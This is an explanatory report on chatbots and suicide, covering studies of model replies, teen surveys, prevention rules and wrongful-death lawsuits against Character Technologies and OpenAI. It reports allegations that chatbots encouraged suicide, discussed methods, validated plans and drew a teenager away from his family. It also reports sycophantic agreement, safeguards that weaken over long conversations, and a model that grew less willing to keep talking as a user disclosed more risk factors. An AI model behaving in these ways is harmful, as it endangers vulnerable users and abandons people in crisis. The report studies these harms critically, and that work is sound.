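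Judd and colleagues studied how a chatbot's replies change as a conversation gets more serious. In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. They rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model, on whether each one named the risk, showed concern, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited further discussion. The more risk factors a client had disclosed, the less likely the model was to invite further discussion. The order of the risk factors varied between clients, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one alarming disclosure at the end. The study tested only one model, and no distressed users took part.

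This withdrawal is worrying because refusing to talk is a common safety measure. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) warn that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation may in effect abandon someone in a crisis. Morrin and colleagues make a similar point, citing research on crisis lines that found callers often improve during a conversation and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. They acknowledge that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

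A chatbot's replies may also get worse as a conversation gets longer. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of replies about suicide and self-harm in conversations of up to 40 turns. According to Morrin and colleagues, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. In December 2025 Anthropic published results from tests of apparently 15 turns, but it gave only overall scores, so readers can't tell when a conversation starts to go wrong.

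In the largest simulation, reported in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to turn 18 reported cases of harm, three of them involving suicide, into 2,160 scenarios. They ran these on four models, producing 157,054 turns of conversation. A smaller OpenAI model classified 37% of the rated replies as making matters worse and 53% as making them better.

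The 37% figure is a poor measure of how often chatbots harm suicidal people. It covers six problems, including addiction and anorexia, and one of the four models was Euryale, which is used much less widely than GPT-5. The judging model received a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation. The simulated users also followed a script in which their condition got worse whatever the chatbot replied, so the study could not measure a chatbot's influence on anyone.

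Companies have since released newer models, so none of these percentages describes the leading chatbots of December 2026. But a chatbot can still pass a test of single replies and then respond badly to someone who has been writing to it for weeks.

### What users report

In autumn 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That would be 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and over 1.35 million with the 900 million that MPR News (2026) used. These users may need help, but the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. Any service with hundreds of millions of users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them. In a 2023 national survey, 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year.

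In a survey published in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked 3,466 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 more directly about harm. Nagata and colleagues report that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

These percentages are probably shares of chatbot users, not of all the teenagers surveyed. Florida Atlantic University's press release for the survey, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, attributes its headline figure of 47.1% with at least one harmful experience to "users" in one place and to "the teens surveyed" in another. Only 60.2% of the teenagers had used a chatbot, so 47.1% of the whole sample would be 78% of users, but the release states that nearly half of users had a harmful experience. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*,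 also states that the base is users. If the 13.0% has the same base, it represents about 270 teenagers, or 8% of everyone surveyed.

That would still be many teenagers nationally. But the researchers had no transcripts, so they could not tell explicit encouragement from a clumsy reply or dark role-play. Boys and heterosexual teenagers reported many harms at higher rates, which the researchers found counterintuitive. The survey also did not establish whether anyone became more suicidal as a result.

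Other users say that chatbots helped them. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) covers both such accounts and the harmful replies that lawsuits have revealed. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of those who had, 91.7% found the advice helpful, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). People tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic chatbot would also get high ratings for helpfulness.

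Personal accounts of a chatbot helping to prevent a suicide are hard to weigh against reported deaths. A death can lead to a lawsuit and news coverage, while a prevented suicide leaves no record unless the person chooses to describe it. Even then, nobody can know what would have happened without the conversation.

### Suicide-prevention rules for chatbots

Health bodies are starting to treat chatbots as a suicide prevention issue. EMJ's *Experts Urge Global Recognition of AI as Public Mental Health Concern* reported that, after a workshop in January 2026, the World Health Organization recommended that governments recognise generative AI use as a public mental health concern. IASP told the World Health Assembly that the rules for AI do not yet adequately reflect what is known about preventing suicide. In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *The US Needs a New Suicide Prevention Plan* called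 for changes to the national strategy, which does not mention AI.

California has gone further with SB 243, a law in force since January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they have made. These reports will not show whether users contacted the service or were safer afterwards.

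The referral rule is sensible for the same reasons as the advice to journalists to print a helpline number, but it may not be enough. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, says in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human. The Geneva event that IASP coordinated in 2026 similarly called for a properly funded handoff instead of "a disclaimer or a list of hotlines". Saltz and Leibowicz add that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. They raise the possibility that chatbots could act as gatekeepers, the suicide prevention term for people with basic training who ask someone about suicide, encourage them to accept help and direct them to it.

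The guidelines for journalists already cover news about chatbot-linked deaths, so it needs no new rules. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* criticised a television programme by the comedian John Oliver for dwelling on how people had died and presenting chatbots as the cause. Such a programme tells a mass audience about a real person's suicide, which is much closer to what Phillips studied than a private conversation with a chatbot is.

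## How lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths use claims about imitation

Families suing chatbot companies over suicides allege that a chatbot encouraged suicide, gave out dangerous information or drew the person away from people who might have helped. They mostly don't claim that the person was copying anyone. The companies bring up songs and television, because American courts have usually rejected attempts to blame a suicide on either. Citing the Werther effect would therefore be awkward for a family, since it would put the chatbot in the same category as a song.

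### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-play service Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, she alleges that the company's chatbots manipulated and sexually groomed her son and encouraged suicide, and that the platform had no way to protect him or alert an adult.

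Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, which makes a company liable for a defective product even if the company was not careless. Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbots write, and that Character.AI is a service, not a product. A Google spokesperson told the ABA Journal that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model (*Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*).

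In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let all the claims proceed except intentional infliction of emotional distress, which she dismissed partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI contributed to the death. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, so no jury will decide that question.

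Conway never mentions the Werther effect, contagion or copycat suicide in her 49-page order. She uses the word "imitating" once, to describe chatbots that play characters from *Game of Thrones*. Sewell talked mainly to these chatbots, but nothing in the order suggests that he was copying a character's suicide.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as a confidant, and that it isolated him from his family, discussed suicide methods with him and validated his plans. They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

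The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The count of ChatGPT's mentions doesn't distinguish encouragement from attempts to help, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The count of Adam's flagged mentions may matter more. If that count is right, OpenAI's own system had detected the danger, and the Raines allege that the company still never stopped the conversations.

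OpenAI expressed sympathy and acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reported. In a court filing that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

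One allegation does involve another person's suicide. Lawdragon (2026), a legal magazine that profiled the family's lawyer, reports that ChatGPT told Adam how a celebrity had died. This is the closest either case comes to the Werther effect, but the resemblance is weak. The celebrity had died years earlier, whereas the media studies measure whether suicides rise within days or weeks of the news. By the family's account, Adam had been confiding in ChatGPT for months, and Lawdragon does not suggest that he admired the celebrity or identified with them. The greater danger is the alleged information about a method, which would be just as harmful without any mention of a celebrity.

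In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, the narrative scholars Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) propose an explanation of such conversations that does not involve imitation. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who builds on whatever the other performer offers and never resists. In one of the plots they identify, the chatbot is the only loyal friend of a misunderstood young person. Unlike a reader of *Werther*, who identifies with someone else's story, a chatbot user is a character in the story as it develops. The three scholars closely read a handful of unusual conversations, so they can describe how these develop but not how often or why they end in harm.

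### Why the companies cite songs and television

Character Technologies' lawyers wrote that chatbots are new but "the principles requiring dismissal are long settled", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Their comparisons included the game Dungeons & Dragons and a song by Ozzy Osbourne.

The leading case about Osbourne's music is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which parents sued the singer and his record company after their son died by suicide. A California appeal court upheld the dismissal. Speech loses First Amendment protection as incitement only if it is aimed at causing an immediate act and is likely to cause it. The judges decided that a record made years earlier for the general public did not meet that test, and that the defendants could not reasonably have foreseen the death.

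*Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* resembles the chatbot cases more closely, because the plaintiffs objected to how Netflix recommended a drama series about suicide to vulnerable young people, as well as to the series itself. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2022, reasoning that the claims still depended on the series' content. A chatbot company could similarly argue that a complaint about its "design" is a complaint about words.

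Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she asked why a chatbot's output counts as speech. Although the First Amendment protects video games, the company had to explain how chatbots resemble them, and in particular who is expressing an idea. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool.

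Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist interviewed in Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), describes her order as a ruling against the claim that it is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and argues that courts should treat chatbots as they have treated other media for decades. Another judge could easily agree with FIRE, since a trial court's preliminary order does not bind other courts.

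Under Florida law, a defendant is not normally liable for the suicide of someone who was not in its custody, and Garcia conceded that the companies had no physical custody of her son. But a business that creates a foreseeable risk to the public has a duty to reduce it. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the risks before they released Character.AI, and Conway ruled that this was enough to establish a duty at that stage of the case.

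### Publisher or defective product

If a chatbot company is treated like a publisher, the family is objecting to its words, and the First Amendment protects most words, including many about suicide. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that ChatGPT's conversations might qualify for protection just as a book about suicide does. The First Amendment matters less if the chatbot is treated as a defective product, because the family is then objecting to how the company built it.

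Conway allowed the product claims only where they concern defects in the app, not "ideas or expressions within the app". She cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver, and the court treated that app as a product. The defects Garcia alleged included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and chatbots with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

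The distinction between a chatbot's design and its words works well for some features and badly for others. Omitting an age check is a design choice regardless of what the chatbot writes. Sycophancy comes from training, which is also part of the design, but it harms users only through what the chatbot writes. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. If that were enough, almost any harmful message could be treated as a design defect, so later courts will probably need a narrower test.

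A company that claims a chatbot's output as its own speech may strengthen its First Amendment defence but weaken any defence under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Ryan Calo, another law professor, argued in the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not protect OpenAI, because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

Pierre points to *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2017), a better precedent for the families than any case about a song. In that case, a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide. Like Carter, a chatbot writes privately to one person and, unlike a record, can respond to what that person has just disclosed. But Carter was a person who could understand what she was urging, and the families would have to connect a chatbot's messages to the decisions of the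 people who built it.

Recent social media cases suggest that juries are open to arguments about design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube to be addictive and awarded $6 million. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns that early victories like the one before Judge Conway may give plaintiffs false hope.

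### The suits against OpenAI in 2026

Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents Garcia and the Raines, had helped file a dozen other complaints against OpenAI in California by October 2026. Many of them are now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431). One judge handles the questions the suits share, but each family still has to prove its own case. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The Raines filed their suit in the same court, and no verdict has been reported.

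Charbel Habib sued on 14 October 2026 over the death of his son Mathias, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias, unprompted, into months of philosophical conversation that convinced him he was bound to suffer. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law expects the suit to join the coordinated proceeding.

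This suit may be the hardest to fit into Conway's distinction, because the alleged harm came from ideas. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards were inadequate and that OpenAI designed it to maximise engagement, and these look more like product claims. Nobody alleges that Mathias copied another person's suicide.

His lawyers add that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT was responsible, because families and police often cannot explain a suicide, whether or not a chatbot was involved. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review in which about half of people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the week or month before their death.

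On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but largely similar suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states' many examples of harm include promoting suicide and failing to discourage it. The states may have an easier task than the families, because a claim of deception depends mainly on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew, and they may never have to prove why a particular person died.

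### Can population research explain one death?

A family suing for wrongful death usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not helped cause the death. The conduct does not have to be the only cause. In California, for example, juries decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor.

Suppose a lawyer tried to meet this standard with research on the Werther effect. The studies give a relative risk, meaning the observed number of suicides divided by the expected number. A simple formula converts it into the share of deaths that would not have happened without the publicity:

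attributable share = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

The pooled relative risk after a celebrity's suicide is 1.13, so there are 113 suicides for every 100 expected. The publicity accounts for 13 of the 113, or about 12%. For suicides by a method that the media had described, the relative risk is 1.30 and the share is about 23%. Both shares are well below the 50% threshold for "more likely than not", which corresponds to a relative risk of 2. If a court knew only that someone had died by suicide in the month after a celebrity's suicide, the odds would be nearly eight to one against publicity as a cause.

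However, the formula can give too low a figure. The 13% rise is an average over everyone, including people who never saw the news. If only half of the 100 expected deaths were among people who had seen it, and all 13 extra deaths were in that group, the share among them would be 13 out of 63, or 21%. The formula also counts only the net change. If publicity caused 20 deaths and prevented 7, the total would still be 113, but the true share would be 20 out of 113, or 18%. Finally, the formula misses anyone who would have died later in the same month but died sooner because of the publicity.

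The 23% figure may overstate the share of people who would otherwise have lived, because some of those it covers might have died by another method even if they had never seen the report.

More fundamentally, both figures concern news coverage. Nobody has estimated a relative risk of suicide from using a chatbot, so the arithmetic cannot establish or rule out a chatbot's role in a death. But it does show that a family could not win by citing the Werther effect alone, even if courts accepted that the effect applies to chatbots.

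The families can reply that their chat logs are evidence about the individual, not an average, and that such evidence can outweigh a low starting probability. With a starting probability of 12%, a court would need evidence about eight times as likely to exist if the publicity had caused the death as if it had not. A chatbot's logs might be that strong if they showed that the user's suicidal thoughts began during the conversations, or that the user had decided to get help and the chatbot talked them out of it.

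But no one can tell from the logs what the person would have done without the chatbot, and the logs leave out most of the person's life. The public has also seen mainly the passages that lawyers chose to quote. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages but that she had not been allowed to see them, because Character Technologies called them trade secrets. Her lawyers argued in another filing that causation was a factual question, which a judge should not decide on a motion to dismiss. That seems right, since the dispute depends heavily on evidence about one person.

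Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, told Psychiatric Times that experts in these lawsuits should find it fairly easy to diagnose symptoms but harder to say what caused them, because there is little solid research on how chatbots affect mental health. He expects the companies to argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares this to the long debate about whether cannabis causes psychosis.

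Garcia alleges in her suit that Sewell's mental health declined after he began using Character.AI. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. This order of events is consistent with harm from the chatbot, but also with an illness that developed over the same months and led him to use the chatbot more.

Techdirt argues that psychiatrists often fail to predict their own patients' suicides, so lawyers and commentators should not be confident that a chatbot caused one. This is a good reason to distrust any account that gives a single cause, but a weaker argument against all liability, because investigating a death afterwards is different from predicting it. Doctors cannot say which smokers will get lung cancer, but they can show that smoking contributes to it.

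Techdirt also objects that nobody has shown a person's hopelessness would have "evaporated" without the chatbot. But a family only needs evidence that the person would probably have survived without it, and someone can survive a crisis while still feeling hopeless. Techdirt accepts that a chatbot could make a crisis worse.

### News coverage of the deaths

Journalists who cover these lawsuits are also reporting on suicides. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. The cases included psychosis and hospital admissions, but suicide was the most common outcome.

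Much of the coverage was poor by the standards of the reporting guidelines. Only 18 of the articles (25%) included crisis resources, and the reviewers classed 29 headlines (41%) as alarmist. Four articles acknowledged explanations other than the chatbot, while 57 did not. The reviewers recorded a type of evidence for 61 articles. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of these and police or medical records in only one.

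Journalists were more careful about legal claims. In 33 of 61 articles the main word for the causal link was "alleged", and only five used "caused". By writing "alleged", a newspaper avoids stating a claim as fact, but readers still don't learn what else might have contributed. A lawsuit is an argument that a particular defendant is responsible, so a journalist who summarises one accurately will tend to repeat a single-cause story unless they add other information.

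It is unclear how much harm this does, since the media research found no clear link between suicide rates and either single-cause explanations or ordinary coverage. Most of the people in these stories were unknown before they died, so a rise like the one after a film star's death is unlikely. Reports that repeat details of methods from the court documents, as some reports on the Raines' suit did, are more worrying. Teenagers who confide in the same chatbot might also identify with the person in the story, but nobody appears to have tested this.
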